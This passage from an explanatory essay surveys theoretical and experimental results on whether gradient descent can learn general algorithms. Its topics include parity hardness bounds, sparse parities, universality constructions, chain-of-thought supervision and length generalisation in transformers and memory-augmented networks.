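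The perpendicular-axes argument applies again. A query can help detect the set S only if its correlation with χ_S exceeds τ, and the squared correlations add up to at most 1, so each query can test for at most 1/τ² sets, or a million when τ = 0.001. There are about 10³⁰ sets for n = 100, so a learner would need around 10²⁴ queries to cover them. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the general bound that learning arbitrary parity functions takes either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

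Each entry of a gradient is an average over the data, so gradient descent fits this description if it uses large batches and its gradients contain some error. It fits less well when each step uses only a few examples, because individual examples then noticeably affect the gradient. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that no theorem extends the statistical query bounds to stochastic gradient descent in general, and that the bounds give provably wrong predictions for some problems. Stochastic gradient descent can even learn parity on a network built to carry out Gaussian elimination, though they call that architecture "extremely unnatural". *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent using gradients over the full data can't learn every function in a class of networks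 whose width grows in proportion to n, because the class includes the parity functions. Most other functions in the class might still be easy to learn.

Abbe and Sandon gave a condition for failure based on one number, the cross-predictability of a random choice of target. To compute it, one draws two targets F and F′ independently, averages F(x)F′(x) over the inputs, squares the result, and then averages over the draws of F and F′. If the target is always the same function, cross-predictability is 1. For uniformly drawn parity functions of n bits, it is 2⁻ⁿ, because the average over inputs is 1 when the two draws are the same and 0 otherwise. Abbe and Sandon proved that if cross-predictability shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in n, certain kinds of training can't beat chance by a fixed margin in polynomially many steps. The proof covers gradient descent with a little random noise,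 which can be exponentially small, and stochastic versions that have noise or make limited use of each example. The result doesn't hold without such restrictions, because exact stochastic gradient descent can learn parity from a carefully chosen starting point.

Ordinary training starts from random parameters, and Abbe and Sandon argue that this randomness can play the same role as noise. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid, with each of the 169 squares black or white at random. The label was whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network fitted its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination could have recovered the rule from fewer than 200 of the training pictures.

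They don't expect the same trouble with photographs. Whether a picture shows a particular object correlates with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top-left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network already computes something slightly correlated with that pixel, which gives gradient descent a starting point that it lacks with a large parity function.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe and other colleagues proposed a measure called globality degree, which takes the transformer architecture into account. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with a count of how often each token occurs, give some usable information about the answer. The parity of all the bits has degree 0 because the number of 1s determines it, while the parity of a hidden half of the bits has a high degree. Long chains of reasoning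 can also have a high degree if the links are in random order and almost all of them are needed to learn anything about the conclusion. The paper argues that transformers trained from scratch can't efficiently learn tasks whose degree grows with the input, even where suitable parameters exist. The evidence for this "globality barrier" consists of experiments and theorems with additional assumptions, so the barrier is less firmly established than the parity bound. Giving the model room for intermediate steps doesn't remove the barrier on its own, but training it on well-chosen steps can.

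### Small hidden sets are learnable

All these bounds weaken sharply if S is known to be small. A parity function on k of the n bits is called sparse, and the number of candidate sets is then the number of ways to choose k positions from n. For n = 30, dividing G² by that number gives:

| Bits in S | Possible sets | Typical size of the target-dependent part, relative to G |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | at most 1/21 |
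| 3 | 4,060 | at most 1/64 |
| 5 | 142,506 | at most 1/377 |
| 15 | 155,117,520 | at most 1/12,455 |

For a fixed k, the number of sets grows polynomially, like nᵏ. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network do learn sparse parities with ordinary training. On small problems this took roughly n^O(k) steps (n raised to a power proportional to k), which is close to the statistical query limit. The error stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

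Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is larger for the relevant weights from early in training, although this can't be seen in the loss or the error during the long flat stretch. Training is therefore not a random search for the right set, even though a random search would also take about n^O(k) steps.

Suppose the target is the product of two unknown bits out of 31, where each bit is +1 or −1, and a hidden unit's weights all start at 1, so that it switches on when most of the bits are +1. For a weight on one bit of the pair, that bit cancels, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is proportional to the correlation between the majority vote and the other bit, which is about 0.144. For any other weight, nothing cancels, and this part is proportional to the correlation between the majority vote and a product of three bits, which is only about −0.005. It is therefore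 29 times as large for the two relevant weights as for the rest. The network's predictions stay poor until those two weights differ clearly from the others.

Gradient descent can find a parity function of k bits if k is small, even though a rule that leaves out one of those bits does no better than guessing. This is because the gradient contains information that the accuracy of partial rules does not. This qualifies the earlier point against Furman's conjecture that gradient descent builds complex programs out of simpler ones.

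Later work has narrowed the gap between what such training needs and what it achieves. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises results showing that a statistical query learner needs on the order of nᵏ queries, or nᵏ⁻¹ examples, to learn a parity of k out of n bits. Stochastic gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry comes close to this, with about nᵏ⁻¹ examples per batch and a number of steps that grows like log n. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derives a similar requirement for network size. Even if a small network could represent a sparse parity, training may need a much wider one before the parity becomes detectable in noisy gradients.

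Each additional relevant bit therefore multiplies the computation gradient descent needs by roughly n, which does not happen with elimination. With k = 3 relevant bits, the computation is modest. At k = 15 and n = 1,000, nᵏ is 10⁴⁵, which is too much computation for any hardware.

### Limits on every efficient learner

Gaussian elimination solves noise-free parity quickly, so the parity results apply only to gradient descent and similar methods. No efficient algorithm can learn certain other rules, at least if modern cryptography is secure.

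Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved the classic result of this kind in the late 1980s. A public-key cipher lets anyone encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt random bits to produce unlimited training examples, each pairing an encrypted message with its original bit. A learner that could use these examples to decrypt new messages even slightly better than guessing would break the cipher. The decryption rule is easy to compute with the key, so a network of moderate size can implement it. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient method of any kind can learn the rule from examples.

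Later proofs cover much smaller networks. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) lists several for networks with a single hidden layer. One needs only slightly more than log n hidden units and assumes that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard. Many of these results let the inputs follow whatever distribution makes learning hardest. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) describes others that hold even for uniformly random bits, again under cryptographic assumptions. In all of them, though, researchers chose the target because it is hard to learn, and developers rarely train a network to learn something like a cipher from its outputs.

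Complexity theorists have also studied the points where gradient descent stops, which are settings where the slope is close to zero. In 2021 John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani proved that finding such a point is intractable in the worst case, even with two variables, assuming that a class of problems called PPAD ∩ PLS contains hard ones. The difficulty arises when the answer has to be accurate to many digits. Gradient descent finds a roughly flat point in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted slope, so each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the number of steps. This result has little bearing on whether gradient descent can find general algorithms, because a network can work perfectly at a point where the loss still has some slope, and the plateaus in Shamir's example are almost flat but aren't solutions.

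### A claimed proof about human-like AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim of this kind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that no tractable method can learn human-like behaviour from data. Their argument doesn't depend on gradient descent.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has error-free samples of situations paired with human behaviour. Ingenia has to find a program of at most a given length that behaves acceptably more often than random choice would. The margin only has to be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the length of the description of a situation. With a choice between two behaviours and n = 1,000, an accuracy of 50.1% could be enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that is not negligible.

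The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, we are given a source of examples, each a string x with a label y of 0 or 1. We are promised that either some short, efficient program predicts y perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and we must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had earlier proved that this problem is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues suppose that Ingenia has a tractable learning method. They run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. They test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this many times, and keep the best program. If that program beats chance, the perfect program must exist, and otherwise it almost certainly doesn't. This would be a tractable way to solve an intractable problem, so they conclude that Ingenia's method can't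 exist. They call any AI system built in the near future a "decoy" that will deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations.

The weak step is running the method on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that those examples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, while Ingenia only required a method for human behaviour. A method that works on human data may fail on the other examples, and then there is no contradiction. Guerzhoy also shows that if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same argument would prove that learning those labels is intractable, although networks learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. The argument would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture's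 average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

Van Rooij and colleagues could defend themselves in two ways. First, they could say that they did restrict the data, by requiring a source that is efficient to sample. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still admits the outputs of cryptographic functions, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles those. Second, they could appeal to their point that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so human behaviour might include data as hard to learn as a cipher's output. But people who calculate on paper leave intermediate steps, which can make learning easier, and it isn't clear that they carry out arbitrary algorithms rather than variations on known ones. Even if a small part of human behaviour were unlearnable, Ingenia only needs to do slightly better than chance across all situations, so failing on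 that part wouldn't matter much.

The low target creates another problem for the claim. Language models trained on human text pick plausible next words far more often than random choice would. Their success can't refute a theorem about what happens as n grows, but it makes it hard to believe that human behaviour is one of the sources from which nothing can be learned.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy explains that the proof shows, under standard assumptions, that some sources of data are easy to sample and follow an efficient rule that no efficient learner can find. This agrees with Kearns and Valiant, and it rules out any method that learns every efficient algorithm from examples alone. It doesn't establish which algorithms are learnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable, and a proof either way would need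 a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

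## Proofs that gradient descent can learn whatever is efficiently learnable

The hardness results for parity allow exceptions for special networks and special starting weights. For any efficient learning algorithm, someone can build such a network that learns equally well when stochastic gradient descent trains it. Other theorems show that much simpler models learn parity quickly if the training data include intermediate steps. In every case, the algorithm must come from the starting weights, the architecture, the training data or a search.

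### Weights as memory

In *On the universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that for any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time and uses polynomially many random examples, a network of polynomial size can reach almost the same accuracy on new inputs through stochastic gradient descent. Training uses one example per step and takes polynomially many steps. The starting weights can be computed in polynomial time without knowing the target function. For parity, the designer has to know Gaussian elimination but not the hidden set S.

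A learning algorithm repeatedly takes a new example and uses it, together with what is already in memory, to update part of that memory. In Gaussian elimination, the memory holds the equations collected so far. A circuit can compute the updates, and a network can contain the circuit, but ordinary training would change the circuit's weights and ruin it. Abbe and Sandon therefore use an activation function with flat stretches and keep the input to every unit in the circuit within those stretches. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent does not change the circuit's weights.

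Other weights serve as the memory, and gradient descent does change those. In a toy version, the output is p = g × w, where w is a stored weight and g is a signal from the circuit, either 0 or 1. If the label is y and the loss is ½(p − y)², the slope with respect to w is g(gw − y). If g = 0, the slope is zero and w keeps its value. If g = 1, w = 0 and y = 1, the slope is −1, and a step with a learning rate of 1 changes w to 1. The circuit has written a bit into memory by setting g. The real construction needs more elaborate gates, but it also works by opening or closing the paths from a stored weight to the output.

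In the toy version, if w is already 1 and y = 1, the prediction is correct, so the slope is zero and the circuit can't write anything. A network like this would learn only from the examples it gets wrong, which are a biased sample. Abbe and Sandon solve this by adding random bits to the inputs. Learning parity doesn't require them, because examples that all have the same label are enough to identify S.

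The construction doesn't need unlimited precision, since it tolerates an error of up to 1/(n²t) in every weight at every step, where n is the number of input bits and t is the number of examples (10⁻⁷ for 100 bits and 1,000 examples). But it does need enough memory for Gaussian elimination, which stores up to n equations of n bits each. A theorem by Ran Raz implies that a network with far fewer than n²/log n connections can't learn parity from polynomially many examples. Some networks that are large enough to compute a parity function are therefore too small to learn which one they should compute.

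The algorithm here, Gaussian elimination, is built entirely into the starting weights, and gradient descent only runs it. Abbe and Sandon say there may be no practical reason to train a network this way.

Gerrit Welper's *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) proves a similar result for a network chosen in advance. If any algorithm can find good weights for the network, gradient descent on some extension of it will find the same weights. Welper offers this as a guide to what redesigning a network could achieve, not as a practical method.

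### Batch size and precision

Abbe and Sandon's networks lose their power when each step averages over many examples. Suppose training adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each step and uses batches of m fresh examples. The network's advantage over guessing is then at most

(J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

where C is the cross-predictability of the targets. J, which Abbe and Sandon call the junk flow, adds up the typical length of the gradient at each step when the labels are random. For large parity functions C is negligible, so at m = 10⁸ the second factor is 0.01.

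*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that averaging gradients over a batch doesn't weaken stochastic gradient descent if the gradients are precise enough. Let b be the batch size, and suppose training rounds every gradient entry, which lies between −1 and 1, to a multiple of ρ. If bρ is below 1/8, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from individual examples. If bρ² is larger than a constant times log n, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner, provided the network's size and the number of steps are polynomial. The theorems don't settle what happens in between.

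| Bits of precision | Can imitate any learner if the batch is below | Only as strong as statistical queries if the batch exceeds a multiple of log n times |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 128 | about 1 million |
| 23 | about 1 million | about 70 trillion |

The condition on bρ makes exact counting possible. If a query has a yes-or-no answer for each example, its average over the batch is a multiple of 1/b. If the error is less than half of 1/b, rounding recovers the exact number of yeses, so in a batch of 1,000 the learner can distinguish 412 yeses from 413.

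A learner can isolate a single example using only exact counts. It counts how many examples in a batch begin with 0 and how many with 1, and picks one of these beginnings at random in proportion to the counts. It then extends the chosen beginning one bit at a time in the same way, using a fresh batch for each bit. If the bits are random and each batch has 1,000 examples, about one example still matches after ten bits. When exactly one matches, the learner can read all its remaining bits at once, because the average of each bit over the batch, counting only matching examples, is either 0 or 1/1,000. The result is an ordinary random example, which the learner can use in any algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination.

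The condition on bρ² comes from sampling error. The average over a batch differs from the average over all possible data by roughly 1/√b. If that difference is much smaller than ρ, rounding hides it, and the batch gives no more information than a statistical query would.

Abbe and colleagues prove similar results for gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step, with the number of training examples in place of b. Learning beyond statistical queries therefore requires each example to have a detectable effect on the gradient, but it doesn't require random batches.

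A training run with 23 bits of precision and a few hundred examples per batch meets the theorem's condition for imitating any learner. But the theorem guarantees only that some network can do this, and the proof again builds that network around the algorithm it is meant to imitate. An ordinary network with random starting weights has no circuit for extracting examples or solving equations.

### Turing-optimality

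Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, wanted a network that discovers a learning algorithm without having it built in. Random starting weights are very unlikely to produce Abbe and Sandon's circuit. The circuit for Gaussian elimination grows with the amount of data, and the chance of drawing all its weights correctly shrinks exponentially as it grows. But the program for Gaussian elimination has a fixed length, so Goel and colleagues use the same small set of weights at every position within a layer (convolution) and in every layer (recurrence). The network can have trillions of units, but the number of shared weights depends only on the size of the program.

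They measure success against Turing machines that take m labelled examples of d bits each and output a classifier. A learner is Turing-optimal if, for every s and k, its error exceeds that of the best machine with at most s states and at most (2dm)ᵏ steps by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner may use more examples than the machines do, but both that number and its running time must be polynomial in d, m, 1/ε and 1/δ. It has to learn parity, because a small machine can perform Gaussian elimination, but it doesn't have to break secure ciphers, because no efficient machine can.

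Gradient descent stores the training data in the network's first layer, one example per row, using one step for each row. With bits written as 1 and −1, the input (1, −1, 1) with the label −1 is stored as (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3). The first three entries are the input times the label, and the last is the label itself, all divided by 3. Multiplying the first three entries by the label and by 3 recovers the input.

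The later layers run a Turing machine on the stored data. Each step changes the tape only near the machine's current position, so a small filter over neighbouring cells can compute it. Applying the same filter in successive layers runs the whole program.

Goel and colleagues give the shared weights that make up this filter a learning rate of zero, so gradient descent never changes them. They draw these weights at random, train the memory layer, repeat this many times, and keep the network that does best on a separate validation set. For any machine with s states, the chance that one draw does at least as well as that machine is at least s^(−cs²), for some constant c. This bound doesn't depend on the number of bits or examples, so the number of restarts needn't grow with either. But if s = 10 and c = 1, the bound is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Goel and colleagues warn that the constants in their analysis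 are "much too large to be meaningful in practice".

The algorithm therefore comes from a search that amounts to guessing short programs encoded as network weights, while gradient descent only memorises the data. The search may not find a general method, because a filter chosen for its performance on one parity problem might work only for that problem. Goel and colleagues suggest testing each filter on several problems to find a reusable algorithm.

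### Intermediate steps as training data

A more practical way to supply an algorithm is to show its intermediate results. Take the running parity of positions 2, 5, 7 and 8 in the string 01100011:

| Position | Bit | Running parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Each new value depends only on the previous value and one more bit. If the training data contain these values, the model has to learn a series of two-bit parity problems, which gradient descent can solve.

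The saving is large compared with searching the 155 million possible sets of 15 bits out of 30. A running parity over 15 bits takes 14 steps. At the last step, the model has to pick the right two out of 43 values (30 input bits and 13 earlier results), which gives 903 possible pairs. The candidates add up across steps instead of multiplying, so the 14 steps have only 9,184 candidate pairs in total.

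In training, the model receives the correct earlier values as inputs, a practice called teacher forcing. After training, it uses its own earlier outputs, so one mistake can make all the later values wrong. But if each of the 14 steps is wrong for at most 0.1% of inputs when the earlier values are correct, the final answer is wrong for at most 1.4% of inputs.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) turned this idea into a theorem in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They combine the relevant bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on up a tree, which takes as many steps as a running parity. With the intermediate results as labels, a simple recurrent network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns the parity of an unknown half of the bits. The network's size, the number of examples and the number of training steps are all polynomial.

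They also trained a transformer the size of BERT on strings of 8 to 256 bits. Without intermediate labels, it had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than two million steps, but with the labels it learned them easily. Wies and colleagues also cite an earlier result from Maxwell Nye and others, who raised a model's accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99% by including the intermediate calculations.

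The theorem extends to every function that a program can compute in polynomial time. The program unrolls into a circuit in which each gate depends on a few earlier values, and the training data include the output of every gate. The theorem therefore covers functions such as the decryption rule of a secure cipher, which no efficient method can learn from inputs and answers alone. The rule becomes learnable here because the intermediate values reveal information about the key.

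### What the model still has to learn

With enough intermediate steps, even a very simple model can learn complicated functions. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studies linear predictors, which write the next token, 0 or 1, by comparing a weighted sum of the input and the earlier tokens with a threshold. A single predictor of this kind can't compute the parity of even two bits, but a chain of them can handle many. Suppose that c of seven relevant bits are 1. The chain needs three tokens:

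- t₁ is 1 if c ≥ 4.
- t₂ is 1 if c − 4t₁ ≥ 2.
- t₃ is 1 if c − 4t₁ − 2t₂ ≥ 1.

The tokens are the binary digits of c, so the last one is the parity. For c = 5, they are 1, 0 and 1. Ten tokens are enough for 1,000 bits. The labels also make the relevant bits easy to find, because t₁ is more likely to be 1 when any one of those bits is 1.

Chains of threshold operations can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Malach concludes that for every such computation there is a data set from which a linear next-token predictor learns a close approximation. But in the proof, that data set comes from a model that already simulates the target program, so the data contains the algorithm and training transfers it to a new model.

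Malach defines the length complexity of a task as the number of intermediate tokens that a model needs for it. Using fewer tokens can make each step much harder to learn. Computing the parity of 1,000 bits takes 999 steps if each step finds the parity of two bits, and the first step has 499,500 candidate pairs. If each step finds the parity of ten bits, the task takes only 111 steps, but the first has about 2.6 × 10²³ candidate sets.

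Malach also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using data that spelled out the multiplication algorithm. It got 96.9% of held-out products exactly right, the same score as a seven-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained on arithmetic. This shows that attention isn't essential for the task. But the network may not have learned multiplication in general, because the training set contained three-quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers and the test used numbers of the same length.

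In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity from intermediate steps in a single gradient update. Part of the solution is built into the model, because its fixed feedforward layer computes the parity of two bits from their average. If bits are 1 or −1, the average is 0 when they differ and 1 or −1 when they match. The layer turns 0 into −1 and both 1 and −1 into 1, which is the parity of the two bits. The supervision provides the order in which to combine bits, so training only has to find which two positions to attend to at each step.

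Kim and Suzuki also consider training in which the model builds on its own earlier outputs instead of the correct ones. At first those outputs are meaningless, so later steps would learn from noise. To prevent this, Kim and Suzuki add extra data for checking whether an earlier output is informative yet, and a filter that sets a step's output to zero if it isn't. With these changes, the number of training steps grows only logarithmically.

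### Data and computing time

In Malach's general theorem, each position in the chain can have its own predictor. To keep the error of a T-step chain below ε, the proof requires each predictor to have an error of at most ε/T, so longer chains need more data. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that apply the same rule at every step, as language models do. It shows that for these models, the number of training examples need not depend on the length of the chain.

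The reason is easiest to see with a finite number N of candidate rules. Suppose a rule produces a wrong chain for more than a fraction ε of inputs. The probability that it nevertheless reproduces m random training chains is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With

m = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples, the learner can therefore eliminate every such rule with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the chain doesn't appear in the formula. For all rules that fit into 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both at 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough.

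The same calculation works if the examples contain only inputs and final answers, so a learner with time to check every rule in a finite class can tell good rules from bad ones without seeing the intermediate steps. Intermediate steps mainly save computing time, because the learner can fit one step at a time instead of searching for a rule whose effects show up only at the end of a long chain. Joshi and colleagues give a simple class of rules that can represent any computation and that a learner can fit efficiently when it sees the whole chain.

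Infinite classes of rules need a finer analysis. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares how the amount of data needed grows with chain length when the learner sees the chain and when it doesn't. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies how many mistakes a learner makes when examples arrive one by one, and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) examines which learner makes the best use of complete chains.

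### Exact arithmetic in very wide networks

Most of these theorems guarantee only a low error rate, but a general algorithm has to be right every time. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer can, with high probability, learn binary addition and multiplication without errors. The proof applies in the limit of infinite width, where there is a formula for the outcome of gradient descent. Averaged over random initializations, the trained network's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend on how similar the new input is to each training input.

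Each training example is a template for a local rule, such as "if both bits in column 3 are 1, write 0 there and carry 1", rather than a complete addition problem. The encoding gives each template its own input direction, perpendicular to all the others. To add two numbers, the encoding activates the templates that match the current bits and carries. The network's output, rounded to 0s and 1s, becomes the new set of bits and carries, and the process repeats. Ten-bit addition needs 40 training examples and at most 20 rounds, although there are about a million possible pairs of numbers. The number of templates grows in proportion to the number of bits, and therefore logarithmically with the number of possible inputs.

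In the weighted sum, every matching template has a positive weight w, and every other template has a negative weight of smaller magnitude. When an output bit should be 1, one matching template adds w to the bit's total, and any non-matching templates that also set the bit reduce it. For addition, there is at most one such non-matching template, and it would take at least four to cancel the match. The total is therefore at least 0.75w when the bit should be 1, and zero or negative when the bit should be 0.

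A single trained network deviates from this average because its starting weights are random, so Back de Luca and colleagues average the outputs of many separately trained networks before rounding. The number of networks they need grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. For addition and multiplication, they checked the theory by evaluating the infinite-width formula. They trained actual networks, with 50,000 hidden units each, only on the simpler task of rearranging bits.

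The method also covers "subtract and branch if negative", a single instruction that can express any program given enough memory. The network learns to execute the instruction and receives the program as part of its input. Back de Luca and colleagues point out that this differs from learning arbitrary programs directly.

The algorithm here comes from the training set and the encoding, which break addition into local rules and keep those rules from interfering much with one another. Gradient descent does more than memorise sums, because the network learns the rules well enough to combine them correctly on numbers outside the training set. But each column has its own templates, so learning to carry in column 3 doesn't help with column 4. Extending the network to longer numbers means adding new templates and training again.

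## Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

A general algorithm works on longer inputs without further training, unlike Back de Luca and colleagues' column templates. Researchers therefore often look for general algorithms by training networks on short inputs and testing them on longer ones. Length generalisation means success on the longer inputs.

### What short strings leave undecided

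Suppose a network gives the correct parity for all 2,046 bit strings of length one to ten. It may have learned parity, or it may have learned a rule that computes parity for strings of up to ten bits and answers 0 for anything longer. Moving the cut-off to any later length gives another rule, so infinitely many rules agree on all 2,046 strings. For strings of eleven bits alone, there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible labelings, because there are 2,048 such strings and each could have either label.

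A few dozen longer strings are enough to separate these rules, because the rule with a cut-off at ten bits gets about half of them wrong. More tests on short strings wouldn't help. A test at 500 bits still can't exclude a rule that breaks down at 501, but a network trained on 40 bits has no obvious reason to learn such a rule.

### Networks with different kinds of memory

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, ran this test on 20,910 models and 15 tasks. They trained on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, generating new ones throughout training, and tested on inputs of 41 to 500. For each architecture, they reported the best score from ten random starts to see whether it could learn the right algorithm at all. They counted a score as a success if at least 90% of output symbols were correct.

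The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the memory they require. Computing a string's parity takes one bit of memory, however long the string is. Reversing a string needs a stack, which gives access only to the item stored last. Adding binary numbers needs a tape, which gives access to every cell. Delétang and colleagues compared plain recurrent networks with ones that had a stack or a tape attached, and also tested transformers and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate internal memory. The stack and tape networks could blend operations such as "push" and "pop" in any proportion, which made them trainable by gradient descent.

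| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Reversing a string | 62% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Binary addition | 50% | 56% | 53% | 100% | 54% |
| Binary multiplication | 50% | 53% | 53% | 59% | 52% |
| Sorting | 28% | 99% | 78% | 71% | 92% |
| Tasks solved, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 |

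Guessing scores 50% on these tasks, except for sorting, where it scores 20%. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that plain recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, but the plain recurrent networks trained here solved only tasks that need a fixed amount of memory. The tape networks are the best evidence here that gradient descent can find general algorithms. They learned binary addition from inputs of at most 40 symbols and added correctly on inputs of up to 500. But researchers had to choose the tape, and it wasn't enough for multiplication, which takes more steps than these networks had.

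The proofs that parity is hard to learn concern cases where an unknown subset of the bits determines the answer, so they don't conflict with the success here, where every bit counts. The training data also included very short strings, which show that each additional 1 flips the answer, and a recurrent network applies the same update at every position.

Transformers did worst, and Delétang and colleagues suspected that the position encodings were the cause. These are the numbers that tell a transformer where each symbol is, and they take unfamiliar values when the input is longer than any in training. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer's activations at length 50 resembled those at length 40, but at length 150 they looked completely different. The transformers had trouble with all five encodings tested. They also had to answer without reading back any of their own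 output.

### Programs in a transformer's own terms

On some tasks transformers do generalise to longer inputs. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which. They used a small programming language called RASP-L, a restricted version of one that Gail Weiss and others had designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Each basic line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The following line outputs 1 if all the bits so far are 1, and 0 otherwise:

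`kqv(x, full(x, 0), full(x, 0), equals, default=1)`

The function `kqv` imitates attention. At each position, it compares a "query" with the "keys" at that position and all earlier ones, then averages the "values" at the positions that match. The keys here are the input bits x, and the queries and values are all 0, so the line searches for a 0. For 1101, it finds a 0 in third place and outputs the value there, which is also 0. For 1111, it finds no match and outputs the default, 1. The program doesn't use the input's length, so it works at every length.

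RASP-L has no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It stores ordinary values as small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at all lengths and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

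Zhou and colleagues found short programs for four tasks, and transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four. One trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 was almost perfect at length 100. Others learned to sort, to find the most common symbol, and to copy a string in which no symbol repeats. A transformer can easily copy such a string by using attention to find the current symbol in the original and then outputting the next one. If symbols repeat, this method no longer reliably finds the right place, and transformers trained on strings of only two symbols failed to copy longer ones. Transformers also failed at addition and parity, doing no better than chance on inputs just five symbols longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues had found no simple program for any of these three tasks.

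In a sharper test prompted by the one-line program above, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to report whether all the bits in a 20-bit string were 1. In the training strings, the last five bits were always 1. A learner that prefers polynomials of low degree would ignore those five bits because they never varied. In RASP-L, however, searching the whole string is simpler than leaving part of it out, so a learner that prefers simple RASP-L programs would check every bit. The transformer was right every time on new strings with a 0 among the last five bits.

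RASP-L provides a rough measure of simplicity for Furman's hypothesis about short programs, at least for transformers, and it led to a prediction that could have failed. But there is no practical way to find the shortest program that fits a data set, and when people say that no short program exists, they often mean only that nobody has written one.

### Getting addition to work

In ordinary notation, the first digit of a sum can depend on every column to its right. Zhou and colleagues reversed the digits of the answer, so each step needs only two digits and the previous carry. They also put a letter before each digit to mark its column. With both changes, 54 + 37 becomes "a5b4 + a3b7" and the answer, 91, becomes "b1a9". Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum.

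When the answer was written in the usual order, the hints were enough for random sums but not for sums with long carries. Random sums rarely contain long carries, because a column passes on a carry from its right only if its two digits add up to 9. This happens one time in ten, so a carry has a one in ten billion chance of passing through ten given columns. A shortcut that uses only a few columns to the right therefore works for almost all random sums. When Zhou and colleagues made carries of every length equally common in training, transformers learned to add longer numbers with the answer in the usual order too.

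For parity, they had the model write a running result after each 1. All models trained on strings of up to 40 bits then had perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings. Having the model write the last digit of the number of 1s before the answer didn't produce significant generalisation, because the model still had to count the whole string in a single step. On the task of finding the most common symbol, intermediate steps made the results worse.

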